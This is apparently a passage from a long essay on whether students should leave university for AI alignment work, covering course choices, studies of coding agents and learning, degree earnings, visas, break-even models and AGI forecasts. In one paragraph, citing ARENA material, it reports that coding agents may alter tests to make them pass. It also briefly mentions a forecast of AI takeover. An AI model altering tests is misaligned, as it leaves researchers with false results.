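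Jurković's choices mostly fit this rule. He took courses he considered obviously useful, including linear algebra and introductory statistics, and skipped others, including operating systems and theory-focused statistics. His current work often calls for the advanced statistics he missed, but he thinks his choices were otherwise close to optimal. At a university without Harvard's custom majors, he would probably have picked applied mathematics, which looks credible on a CV without taking up too much time.

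This is one person's judgment of his own decisions, and he can't know what the other courses would have done for him. The Canadian graduate, who took the more conventional route, similarly found much of the mathematics valuable but far less of the computer science. Two accounts are limited evidence, but they suggest that a student who drops courses should drop mathematics last.

### Depth against speed

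Krishnamurthi would object to rationing difficult courses. He thinks people acquire depth by struggling with hard material and failing at it. Students who overload themselves run out of time, get an AI to do the work "just this one time", and miss the failure they would have learned from. He also warns students against specialising before they know enough about the material or themselves, because they end up pursuing whatever is in the headlines.

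That last warning fits alignment well. Nanda says that interpretability has fads that last a year or so, and that newcomers keep working on them after the field has moved on. His most recent example is the sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into parts that people may be able to interpret. He worked on sparse autoencoders himself and now thinks the time for small improvements to them has passed. A student who left university to specialise in them would have had to change direction soon afterwards, though the linear algebra they learned would still have been useful.

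The same example can also be used against universities, since a lecture course written at the height of the fad would still be teaching it after it had passed. Methods date quickly wherever a student learns them. A degree is better for learning subjects that barely change, such as probability, while a research group is better for finding out which ideas researchers have recently abandoned.

A commenter on Jurković's essay makes a more radical case for depth, arguing that the right balance depends on how much outstanding work is worth compared with typical work, given a person's talent and position. If rare outstanding results matter most, it can make sense to spend half one's time on obscure theory of uncertain relevance.

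Whether long study of theory is worthwhile depends on how much it raises the chance of an outstanding result. As a made-up example, suppose an outstanding result is worth 100 ordinary ones, and a researcher who never stops to study would produce ten ordinary results in five years, with a 2% chance of an outstanding one. The expected total is 10 + 2 = 12. Spending half the time on theory cuts the ordinary results to five. If it also raises the chance of an outstanding result to 10%, the expected total rises to 5 + 10 = 15, but if the chance rises only to 5%, the total falls to 5 + 5 = 10. No one seems to have measured this effect, so people on both sides are relying on intuition.

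Even if the argument is right, it is a poor defence of staying for the degree, because according to the reply itself, college years don't offer nearly enough of this kind of study. A student persuaded by it might do better with a year of reading than with two more years of required courses, if they could find someone to fund it and someone to correct their misunderstandings.

The argument for starting research quickly is that people find out what they need to learn by doing it. Nanda says a common mistake is to spend months reading papers before writing any code, and he thinks people know better what to study once they have discovered gaps in their knowledge during a project. He also says novices often become confident in their ideas well before they can recognise the bad ones, so he thinks it is good for them to pursue an exciting idea once or twice and discover that it was wrong.

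Like Krishnamurthi's position, this one holds that people learn by failing. Small research projects fail more often than problem sets do. Krishnamurthi adds that the struggle must be structured in the right way. A good mentor can provide that structure as well as a course can, and perhaps better. A student working alone often has neither a mentor nor a course, so independent study is the weakest option on either view.

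### What coding agents have changed

Krishnamurthi bases his claim that AI rewards people who already know a lot on his own experience and what other experts have told him. There is now some experimental evidence too. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a variant of noughts and crosses as a web page. Some students had an agent that edited their code directly. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. All the students then answered questions about their code, and after that tried to add features to it without the agent.

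The students with the agent finished the first task faster and more accurately, but understood their code much less well, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. They did slightly better when adding features, but only because they started with better code. Once the researchers adjusted for that, the students with the agent did worse.

Among students who used the chatbot, those who knew more about web programming wrote better code. Among students who used the agent, prior knowledge made no clear difference to the code, but it still strongly predicted how well they understood it. The agent therefore made working code easier to produce, but not easier to understand. The study used GPT-4.1, an older model, and a task that took less than an hour, so it can't show what happens to researchers over months.

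*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) found a similar pattern among 55 students. Those with AI help scored 0.89 on the coding tasks, compared with 0.69 for those without. Immediately afterwards, 48% of the students with AI help could accurately recall a line of their code, compared with 85% of the others. At a later check, 41% of the students with AI help could not recall any line, compared with 4% of the others. Recalling a line is a crude measure, since good programmers forget code they understood, but the gap is large.

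The evidence is mixed on Krishnamurthi's warning that people without depth fail without noticing. Students in the experiment by Balepur and colleagues reported that they understood less when they used the agent, but preferred it because it was quick and easy. *From Prompting to Verification* (2026) found that people can recognise the limits of AI-written code and still lack the skill to address them, and recommends teaching the evaluation of such code as a skill in its own right. Practitioners surveyed for *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) also seem aware of the trade-off, as 64.2% named skill degradation as a challenge and the same share reported significant learning benefits.

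*New ARENA material* notes that agents quickly write a decent first version of an experiment and its tests, but may alter the tests to make them pass if they keep working on it. A student researching AI cheating could therefore get a false result because an agent altered the tests. One of the new exercises gives students a failed attempt to steer a model, much like the happiness exercise, and asks them to explain why it failed. Agents have made that skill more valuable, while knowing the right command in a programming library matters much less than it did.

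Advice on how to study has shifted accordingly. ARENA used to tell students to do the exercises without an AI assistant. It now leans towards advising them to use AI to get through the material faster and do only selected exercises by hand. Nanda thinks it is a mistake not to make language models a core part of writing research code, and that they are a good part of the reason his fellows improved so much within six months. Krishnamurthi uses AI to learn about subjects like geology, but works through anything central to his own expertise by hand.

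A student can follow all three by deciding in advance which parts of the work are central. For an empirical alignment researcher, these probably include the experimental design and the statistics, while an agent can draw the plots. The experiment by Balepur and colleagues also suggests a simple check, which is to finish a piece of work with an agent, then close the agent and try to change the code without help. This works equally well in a lecture course, in a fellowship or at home.

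## What a finished degree secures: earnings, jobs and visas

A student who learned a computer science degree's worth of material from ARENA's exercises and a good mentor would still lack the degree. How much that matters depends on the student. It might not affect an American with a job at a safety organisation for years. A foreign student in the US who withdraws could have 15 days to leave the country.

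### What graduates earn

Americans who finish a bachelor's degree earn about 50% more than those who start college and leave without one. The earnings in the table come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Median weekly earnings of full-time wage and salary workers* and cover people aged 25 and over. The unemployment rates are also from the Bureau. The figures are for 2025 and leave out October, when a government shutdown stopped data collection.

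| Highest education | Median weekly earnings | Unemployment, ages 16–24 | Unemployment, ages 25–54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's degree only | $1,578 | 7.0% | 2.7% |
| Some college, no degree | $1,062 | 7.8% | 4.0% |
| High school only | $966 | 11.1% | 4.7% |

The gap between the first two rows is $516 a week, or about $26,800 a year. People with some college but no degree earn only $96 a week more than people who stopped at high school.

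Among people aged 25 to 54, the unemployment rate for those who never finished their degree is about 50% higher than the rate for graduates. The rates for under-25s with and without a degree are almost the same, but they are a poor guide to what happens to dropouts because the "some college" group includes many people who are still enrolled and want a part-time job.

### How much of the gap the degree causes

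Students often leave college because they run out of money, fall ill or fail their courses, and any of these could lower their later earnings even if they had a diploma. Graduates also tend to have had better school grades and richer parents. The raw earnings gap between graduates and people with "some college" therefore overstates the degree's effect. It is an especially bad guide for someone like Kaufman, who left Harvard for a research job, because few people in the "some college" group left for a similar reason.

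Economists try to get around this by comparing similar students whom a rule happened to treat differently. *The Returns to College Admission for Academically Marginal Students* (Seth Zimmerman, 2014) compares applicants whose school grades fell just above or just below the cut-off for a large public university in Florida. The two groups were nearly identical, but those just above the cut-off were much more likely to attend a university. Admission raised their earnings 8 to 14 years after high school by 22%.

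*The Returns to College Persistence for Marginal Students* (Ben Ost, Weixiang Pan and Douglas Webber, 2018) is a closer match to the dropout's choice. It compares students whose grades were just low enough for their university to dismiss them with students who narrowly avoided dismissal. The dismissed students saved on tuition and earned more at first, but later earned less than those who stayed. Within eight years, the students who stayed had recovered the cost of staying.

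Both studies are about students near the bottom of the grade range. A student who can get a research job at 20 may gain less from a degree, since they can already show their ability in another way. They could also gain more, since strong graduates can get better-paid jobs. Still, the studies are good evidence that a degree raises earnings, though probably by less than the raw 49%.

Part of that rise is the credential effect. David Jaeger and Marianne Page's *Degrees Matter* (1996) used survey data on both years of education and degrees to compare people who had studied for equally long with and without a diploma. It attributed more than half of the return to four years of college to the diploma. That estimate is probably too high, because people who spend four years at college without graduating may differ from graduates in ways that employers can see.

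In 2006 a leading Colombian university cut the coursework for its economics degree by 20% and for its business degree by 14%. *The Effect of Human Capital on Earnings* (Arteaga, 2018) found that wages fell by about 16% for economics graduates and 13% for business graduates, even though the students were as able as before and received the same certificate. Employers were evidently paying for something students learned in the missing courses, and not only for the certificate and the ability it signals.

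The two findings are compatible, since a degree can raise earnings through both the certificate and the learning. But how much each contributes matters a lot to a student deciding when to leave.

### Leaving with one year left or with three

Suppose a whole degree raises a person's earnings by an amount G. A share s of that comes from the certificate, and the rest builds up evenly over four years of study. A student who leaves with k years left then gives up

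G × [s + (1 − s) × k/4]

If the certificate itself accounts for half of the gain from a degree, which is close to Jaeger and Page's estimate, a student who leaves with one year left gives up 63% of the gain. A student who leaves with three years left gives up 88%, or 29% for each year saved. If the certificate were worth nothing, both students would give up 25% for each year saved.

The final year is therefore worth far more than any earlier year, unless the credential effect is close to zero. A student with one year left needs a reason why the work can't wait. A job offer with a fixed start date might be such a reason, but a plan to study alone would not. A student with three years left loses more in total by leaving but gains three years of work. They are also less certain to finish if they stay, so their expected loss is smaller than the full value of the degree.

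The formula weights all learning equally, which is clearly wrong for a student who skips operating systems and keeps statistics. It also uses one value of s for everyone, though s is probably lower at a university whose name alone impresses recruiters.

### What leaving costs over a career

A student with two years left might earn $40,000 a year by leaving now, or pay $12,000 a year to stay. (These figures are illustrative, but the earnings gap used below is official.) By the time they would have graduated, leaving would have put them 2 × ($40,000 + $12,000) = $104,000 ahead. If the degree causes half of the $26,800 earnings gap, which is roughly in line with Zimmerman's 22%, a student who stays would then earn $13,400 a year more for the rest of their career.

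Over a 40-year career, they would earn the higher pay for 38 years, so leaving would cost them 38 × $13,400 − $104,000, or about $405,000. Over a 7-year career, they would earn it for only five years, so leaving would make them $104,000 − 5 × $13,400, or $37,000, richer. The table also shows the results under two other assumptions.

| Assumption | Cost of leaving, 40-year career | Cost of leaving, 7-year career |
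|---|---|---|
| Degree causes half the gap | $405,000 | −$37,000 |
| Degree causes the whole gap | $914,000 | $30,000 |
| Half the gap, but the student leaves for two years of unpaid study | $485,000 | $43,000 |

Even a student who expects a very short career loses money by leaving for unpaid study, because they give up the degree without gaining two years of pay.

The student has to choose before finding out how long their career will be. In the first row, leaving pays on average only if they are at least 92% sure of the 7-year career, because the possible loss is eleven times the possible gain. Future money is usually worth less than money now, and discounting it at 3% a year lowers the figure to 82%. Very few forecasters are that confident. (The forecasts themselves are a matter for the next section.)

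This calculation covers only the student's own finances, and someone who leaves to reduce existential risk may gladly accept a loss. But most of that loss would come if advanced AI arrived late, and they would then have decades ahead in which they might need the money. Returning to finish the degree would limit the loss, if the university still allowed it.

### Whether the premium will last

The 40-year figure assumes that graduates keep their 2025 advantage into the 2060s. If the advantage halved immediately, the cost in the first row would fall from $405,000 to about $151,000. Most of the evidence on whether AI is already shrinking the advantage is about people's first jobs.

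*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) analysed US payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. It divided occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or take over. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22–25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others, compared with 15% lower a year earlier. The paper found no comparable gap for experienced workers and no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

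The gap came mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, which is bad news for a student about to look for a first job. It was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising in those where AI mostly complements workers. *You're (not) Hired*, a Census Bureau working paper, found a similar pattern in government records. Employment of 22–24-year-olds fell by 12% over ten quarters in the combinations of industry and state most exposed to AI.

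Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked at recent graduates' unemployment in June, July and August 2026, reasoning that any harm from AI should show up when many new graduates are looking for work. They found no spike compared with earlier summers, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who had stopped looking but still wanted a job added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate didn't rise significantly either.

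These results conflict less than they seem to. Someone who can't find a programming job and works in a café instead lowers employment in an exposed occupation without adding to unemployment. The New York Fed estimated that in early 2026, 41.5% of recent graduates worked in jobs that don't typically require a degree, while about 5.7% were unemployed. Fairlie and Wu's survey data may also be too noisy to show a small effect.

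AI may not be the main cause of the weak market for young workers. The Daily Upside reported that New York Fed researchers attribute 64% of the rise in young graduates' unemployment since the pandemic to remote work, which makes new staff harder to train. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) quotes the Harvard economist David Deming as saying that junior hiring began to decline about six months before ChatGPT appeared. The gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found persisted when they controlled for remote work but shrank when they controlled for the education levels of occupations. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and they don't claim to have shown that AI caused it.

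Worryingly for students, these findings could mean that a degree now protects them less. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI substitutes best for knowledge that has been written down, which they call the core of formal education, and less well for what people learn through experience. If so, two years of work might protect a student better than two more years of lectures. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* also reports that young graduates are considerably more likely than young non-graduates to work in occupations exposed to AI.

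But a degree may matter more when there are fewer entry-level jobs, because employers can be choosier. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) found that the number of graduates in exposed occupations rose while the number of non-graduates fell, with the losses among young non-graduates. Graduates' unemployment rate in the more exposed occupations still rose by 0.55 percentage points.

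The second interpretation currently has slightly better support for a student deciding whether to leave university, because the relevant comparison is with people of the same age who have no degree. InContext's *What's behind the decreasing college graduate unemployment advantage* found that in June 2025, unemployment among people aged 22 to 27 was 4.6% for graduates and 7% for those without a degree. The Economic Policy Institute reports that unemployment has risen for both groups over the last three years. A student who leaves because the graduate job market looks bad would probably face a worse one, unless they already have a job.

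Employers' plans suggest that the kind of work matters as well. In *Will AI Replace Juniors*, Rost and Stephany (2026) surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms, who expected AI to reduce their hiring of both new and experienced staff over the next two years, but of new staff more. Rost and Stephany also asked the managers to imagine needing extra capacity for work that was randomly described as either standardised or requiring judgement and independent problem-solving. Managers given the second description were less willing to use AI instead of a new employee, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. Neither a diploma nor an early start guarantees the ability to do such work, so a student could ask which would better prepare them for it.

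### Where the certificate is a condition of entry

The student's prospects in alignment may depend less on the average earnings premium than on a few employers and institutions that require a degree. Some AI companies and safety organisations hire people without one, but doctoral programmes in the United States almost always require it. This matters for a student who might want to lead research, since most research leads have a PhD.

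Degree requirements for government jobs vary by post. The Office of Personnel Management, which sets hiring standards for the US federal government, accepts three years of general experience in place of a bachelor's degree for many entry-level administrative jobs, but it requires computer scientists to have a degree that includes enough computing, mathematics or statistics. Someone who wants to evaluate AI systems for a government agency should look up the standard for that job before leaving university, rather than rely on general claims about skills-based hiring.

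Many policy institutes also ask for a degree, and in policy work a good reputation may not make up for the lack of one. Zach Stein-Perlman left college to work on AI safety and later worked at AI Impacts, a research group. He had assumed that a degree mattered mainly to people who didn't know his work and to bureaucratic institutions such as universities and governments. After leaving AI Impacts and looking for work in AI governance (the part of AI safety concerned with policy, law and institutions), he concluded that it mattered even to people who knew his work.

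He attributes this to many governance organisations' worry that they will appear unserious if they hire or publicly collaborate with someone without credentials. He thinks this worry is often rational. An institute might be certain that a dropout writes excellent reports and still prefer a graduate, because the officials who read the reports will look up who wrote them. A recommendation from a respected researcher, which can get someone a job in technical alignment, would reassure the institute but not the officials. Stein-Perlman also found that organisations run by unconventional people in AI safety sometimes care about credentials, because they too work under constraints.

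He cautioned people against leaving college to increase their impact "unless they have a great plan", but he called his evidence "pretty weak" because it came from general considerations and impressions of a few experiences. He didn't say how many employers had turned him down or whether any had mentioned his degree. When someone asked whether he could go back to Williams, his former college, he said he was pretty sure he had better options than finishing. This is consistent with his warning, because a degree can be useful and still not be worth the years it would take to get.

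The warning matters most for a student who hopes to advise governments. A student who wants to run experiments on language models can give it less weight. But people do move from research into policy, and a researcher who does so years later might need the degree they left unfinished.

### Foreign students in the United States

Foreign students have far less freedom to leave, which is probably why Jurković stayed at Harvard. Most foreign undergraduates hold F-1 student status, and for them the consequences of leaving are roughly as follows.

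1. **Student status ends.** F-1 status depends on full-time study. If the university's international office authorises a withdrawal in advance, the student has 15 days to leave the United States. A student who simply stops attending gets no such period, while a graduate gets 60 days.

2. **A leave of absence usually has the same effect.** The student normally has to spend it abroad, and after more than five months away generally needs new immigration documents to return. An American can use a leave to try out a job in Berkeley, but an F-1 student usually can't.

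3. **The student loses the work permission that comes with graduating.** Optional Practical Training lets F-1 graduates work in their field for a year, and graduates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics can apply for two more. Three years is long enough for several research fellowships or a first job. Enrolled students can do some work in their field after their first academic year, for example in an internship that forms part of their course, if the university authorises it. This is often the best way for them to try alignment research in the United States.

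4. **An ordinary work visa becomes hard to get.** The H-1B visa is for jobs that normally require a bachelor's degree in a specific field, and the worker has to hold such a degree or its equivalent. US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) can count three years of specialised work or training as one missing year of university. A student who leaves with one year left would need about three years of experience, and one who leaves with three years left would need about nine. They would also need evidence that others in the profession recognise their expertise, and would probably have to gain most of the experience abroad.

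5. **The employer may have to enter a lottery.** The government issues up to 85,000 new H-1B visas a year under its main cap, 20,000 of them for people with advanced degrees from US universities. Universities and nonprofit research organisations are exempt from the cap, which could help a worker at a safety nonprofit that qualifies. The exemption doesn't remove the degree requirement.

A recent change to the H-1B rules makes graduating in the United States more valuable. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on new H-1B petitions for workers outside the country. USCIS later said that employers don't have to pay it for someone who changes status from within the United States, such as a graduate moving from F-1 to H-1B. A student who left university and went home could cost a future employer $100,000 more than a classmate who stayed to graduate. The requirement was to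 expire after 12 months unless the president extended it, so students should check whether it still applies.

The government also changed the lottery for the 2026 round, giving each employer's application between one and four entries depending on how the salary compares with others for the same occupation and area. This favours experienced workers over new graduates. It also makes the three years of post-graduation work permission more important, since a graduate can enter the lottery several times while earning more each year. In August 2025, the Department of Homeland Security proposed admitting students for a fixed period of up to four years instead of for as long as they keep studying.

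The main route that requires no degree is the O-1A visa, for people with extraordinary ability in science, education, business or athletics. An applicant without a major international award must meet at least three of eight criteria, which include original contributions of major significance, scholarly articles, judging other people's work, a high salary and a critical role at a distinguished organisation. USCIS then considers whether the evidence as a whole shows that the person is among the small percentage at the very top of their field. The visa has no annual cap and lasts up to three years at first, but the applicant needs a US employer or agent to file the petition.

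A few exceptional young researchers might qualify after publishing influential papers and reviewing for conferences. A typical second-year student would not, and a place on a fellowship such as MATS wouldn't be enough by itself. Any foreign student considering this route should ask an immigration lawyer to assess their record before withdrawing. Otherwise, if the petition fails, they may already have left the country.

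### Foreign students in the United Kingdom

British rules are similar for students who leave early but more flexible for those who graduate. The university has to report a student who withdraws, and the Home Office normally cuts the student's remaining permission to stay to 60 days. Only students who complete their course can apply for the Graduate visa, which lets them stay for two years after a bachelor's degree and take almost any job. The two years will drop to 18 months for people who apply from January 2027.

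The two countries differ most in their visas for skilled workers. The UK's Skilled Worker visa has generally required a graduate-level job since July 2025, when the Home Office also raised the standard minimum salary to £41,700, with lower thresholds for some applicants, including many under 26. The worker doesn't need a degree, however, so a dropout with an offer from a London safety organisation licensed to sponsor visas could qualify straight away. The same person might need years of experience before qualifying for an H-1B. The UK's Global Talent visa doesn't require a degree either, though applicants usually need an approved body to endorse them as leaders or potential leaders in their field.

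Graduates of leading universities outside the UK can also apply for the UK's High Potential Individual visa, which lets them live and work there for two years without a job offer. They must have received their degree within the last five years from a university on the government's list, which has included both Harvard and MIT. An American who left either one before graduating would not be eligible.

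## How the expected arrival of advanced AI changes the value of a year

Two more years at university take up 5% of a 40-year career but 40% of a five-year one. This extends Jurković's argument about hard courses to the rest of a degree. But the percentages don't account for the fact that a student who stays usually does some alignment work along the way and may do better work afterwards.

### How long a degree takes to pay for itself

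Suppose a student has d years of study left. While enrolled, they get through a share s of the alignment work they could do full-time. After graduating, they are m times as productive as they would have been if they had left. T is the working horizon in years. Counting output in years of full-time work, leaving yields T. Staying yields

s × d + m × (T − d) if T is greater than d, or

s × T if T is d or less.

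If the horizon ends before graduation, the student who stayed has only part-time work to show for it, so leaving wins. With a longer horizon, staying can catch up. The two choices are equal when T = s × d + m × (T − d). Collecting the terms in T gives (m − 1) × T = d × (m − s), so the break-even horizon is

T* = d(m − s) / (m − 1)

Another way to get the same answer is to treat the lost work as a debt. A student with two years left who manages 30% of full-time output while enrolled loses 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 years of work by staying. If the degree then makes them 20% more productive, they win back 0.2 years of work in each year after graduating. They need seven years to win back all 1.4, so staying breaks even nine years from now. The table shows how much the answer depends on the inputs. (All values of d, s and m in this section are illustrative.)

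| Years of study left (d) | Output while enrolled (s) | Productivity after the degree (m) | Break-even horizon (T*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 9 years |
| 2 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 4.8 years |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 6 years |
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 4.5 years |

A student can raise s by choosing courses that leave time for research, as Jurković did. Increasing s from 0.3 to 0.6 cuts the break-even horizon by three years.

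The last row rests on the assumption that one more year of study raises productivity as much as two years would. That is plausible if most of the benefit comes from the credential. If it comes from learning and builds up evenly, the final year might add only 10%, and the break-even horizon would be eight years.

Students will probably guess m too high, because m compares a graduate with someone who has spent the same years at work. A student who joins a strong research team might learn more there than in two years of lectures. If so, m is below 1, and a student who stays at university never catches up, however long the horizon. For someone who wants to advise a government, or needs a degree for a visa, m could be well above 1.5. The graduate's advantage may also fade as both people gain experience. If a 20% advantage disappeared five years after graduation, the graduate would make up only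 1.0 of the 1.4 years they had lost.

The formula also overstates the value of leaving, because it counts the student's output as full from the first day. If they spent six months looking for a job and produced nothing useful in that time, the break-even horizon would fall from nine years to 6.5. A year of searching would reduce it to four. Both figures assume that a student who stays can search before graduating.

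For a student with two years of study left, leaving gains the most when the horizon T is also two years, because a student who stays would graduate just as their work stops mattering. Leaving gains 1.4 years of work in that case, but only 0.7 if T is one year.

### Averaging over an uncertain horizon

Nobody knows T, so a student has to average over several possible values. Suppose they give equal chances to horizons of 2, 5, 10 and 20 years, and use the inputs from the first row of the table above.

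| Horizon | Leaving yields | Staying yields |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 | 0.6 |
| 5 years | 5 | 4.2 |
| 10 years | 10 | 10.2 |
| 20 years | 20 | 22.2 |
| Average | 9.25 | 9.3 |

The result is almost a tie, because the mean of these four horizons is 9.25 years and the break-even point is nine. The comparison should use the mean because every extra year after graduation adds the same 0.2 to the value of staying. A student who used the median, which is 7.5 years, would conclude that they should leave. The median is lower because a small chance of a very long horizon hardly affects it, but raises the mean a lot.

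Forecasters usually publish their median estimate of the time until advanced AI arrives. Someone whose median is five years may have a mean of ten if they think AI progress could stall for decades.

### Whether short horizons deserve extra weight

So far a year of work has counted equally in every case. If work counts double when the horizon is two or five years, leaving yields 7.33 on average and staying 7.0. Even 9% extra weight on the two short cases would be enough to put leaving ahead, so the choice of weights alone can determine which option is better.

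Scenarios in which AGI arrives soon may deserve extra weight because alignment work is scarcer in them. If AGI arrives in five years, few people will have had time to work on the problem, so one person's contribution will be a larger share of the total than if it arrives in 20 years. By then, many more people will have entered the field, and some of them might have done the same work anyway.

The argument for giving short horizons less weight is that a newcomer can do little in a short time. If advanced AI were two years away, most second-year students would spend much of that time learning to do research, and the people making the important decisions would already be in their jobs. If the student's work has no value in the two-year case, the five-year case has to count three times as much as the longer ones for leaving to be the better choice.

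One first-year student published a calculation that strongly favors building skills first. The student values rushing into alignment research at 5 units of impact if timelines are short and 2 if they are medium, and staying in university to build foundations at 0 if they are short and 50 if they are medium. If both timelines are equally likely, rushing is worth 3.5 on average and staying is worth 25. The student would have to be about 91% sure of short timelines for rushing to be the better choice.

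Nearly all of that comes from valuing investing at 50 in the medium case, a number the student admits is made up. If the value were 5, the threshold would fall to 37.5%. Two more years of study seem unlikely to make someone's later work 25 times as valuable as that of a person who started early. The method is still sound, and other students can repeat it with their own numbers.

The discussion *Should i drop uni, because of AI?* includes a similar argument. The student who started it, a 19-year-old studying mathematics, expected AI to do their future job by graduation and was thinking of learning a trade instead. One commenter pointed out that skipping university won't achieve much if civilisation collapses in two or three years. They would therefore base the decision on the plausible futures in which it matters more, and look for some other way to influence the rest. Another commenter had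 dropped out of a master's degree because of AI and didn't regret it, but advised the student to stay prepared for AI to progress slowly.

That reasoning applies less well to someone leaving to do alignment research, since their work might affect whether the collapse happens. It still applies to a student who would need two years to become useful. Extra weight seems justified for horizons of around three to six years, because a newcomer would have time to contribute but would use up much of it by finishing a degree. It is harder to justify for a one-year horizon, unless the student can already do the work.

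### What forecasters expect

Forecasters disagree by more than 20 years, partly because they are forecasting different things. The shortest prominent forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group best known for *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario of how AI might overtake people. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive during 2027. It defines this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. It also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

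Lifland and colleagues' main new evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On Anthropic's own benchmark index, progress was 1.9 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is roughly the result of adding 80% of the extra 0.9 to 1. Three months earlier, they had put the chance of such a large effect by November below 4%, even in their most aggressive model.

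They then projected the trend forward in several ways. Their full model, adjusted to match METR's estimate, gave a median date of February 2027 for the arrival of a superhuman researcher. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

The methods' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them use data from Anthropic. METR thought the true acceleration could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caution that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. METR also cautioned there that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. But METR thought the index might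 understate future progress if AI automates more of the research.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, thinks the update goes in the right direction but too far. He puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if there were no slowdown and still nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He also reports that Paul Christiano now thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months at the current pace.

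In late October 2026, the median forecasts on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, were September 2027 for a "weakly general" AI and November 2030 for the first general AI. A weakly general AI has to pass a set of tests that includes a school mathematics exam and an old video game. A general AI has to pass much harder tests, including passing for human in a two-hour conversation and assembling a model car. Alignment research doesn't require physical assembly, so AI could take over most of it before any system passes all the harder tests.

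Surveys of experts give later dates. In December 2024, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), they gave a 50% chance of this by 2042. When asked instead about automating every occupation, they gave 2098. A 56-year difference between answers to such similar questions suggests that many respondents didn't have a settled forecast. Only about 10% of those invited responded, and researchers at leading AI companies were probably underrepresented.

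The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of experts in April and May 2026, and their median forecast for the arrival of AGI was 2050. The panel defined AGI as AI that surpasses the top 10% of professionals in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person (Lee, 2026, *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*). The median is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, so it would be later if it included futures in which AGI takes longer or never arrives.

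Lee contrasts these definitions with the *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, which predicted "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. Nobody will be able to score that prediction fairly, and a student can't use it to decide how many years to plan for.

The next table shows what each forecast would mean for a student with two years left, if their work stopped mattering at the median date. It uses s = 0.3 and m = 1.2 again, and counts whole years from 2026.

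| Forecast | Median date | Horizon | Gain from leaving, in years of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher, Lifland and colleagues | 2027 | 1 year | 0.7 |
| First general AI, Metaculus | 2030 | 4 years | 1.0 |
| Machines better at every task, AI Impacts | 2042 | 16 years | −1.4 |
| AGI, Forecasting Research Institute | 2050 | 24 years | −3.0 |

The possible loss from leaving is larger than the possible gain. A student who thinks advanced AI will arrive in either 2027 or 2050 would have to be at least 81% sure of 2027 for leaving to produce more work on average. They could still choose to leave with less confidence if they thought their work would matter more in the 2027 case.

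Single dates also hide a lot of uncertainty. The middle half of the Metaculus forecasts for general AI runs from March 2028 to October 2036. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project published Brendan Halstead's forecast for an automated coder, an AI so good that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. His model gave a nearly 90% chance of this by January 2035, but he lowered it to 80% to allow for obstacles the model might have missed. He and his colleagues have since moved towards earlier dates, but his caution about unknown obstacles is still reasonable.

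### How far the forecasts have moved

A student who had planned around the AI Futures Project's forecasts since 2025 would have changed their plans more than once. *AI 2027* described AI surpassing people in 2027. In December 2025 the group published a new model with dates about four years later, according to 一色's *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (2026). The model put AI that can write software almost autonomously in May 2031 and superintelligence in July 2034. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that by February 2026 the group had concluded that progress was running at about two-thirds of the pace in *AI 2027*, and expected AGI between 2029 and 2032.

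Forecasts then began to move earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the group estimated that progress since *AI 2027* had run at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. By November all the forecasters in the latest update expected a superhuman researcher, a more demanding milestone than an automated coder, in 2027.

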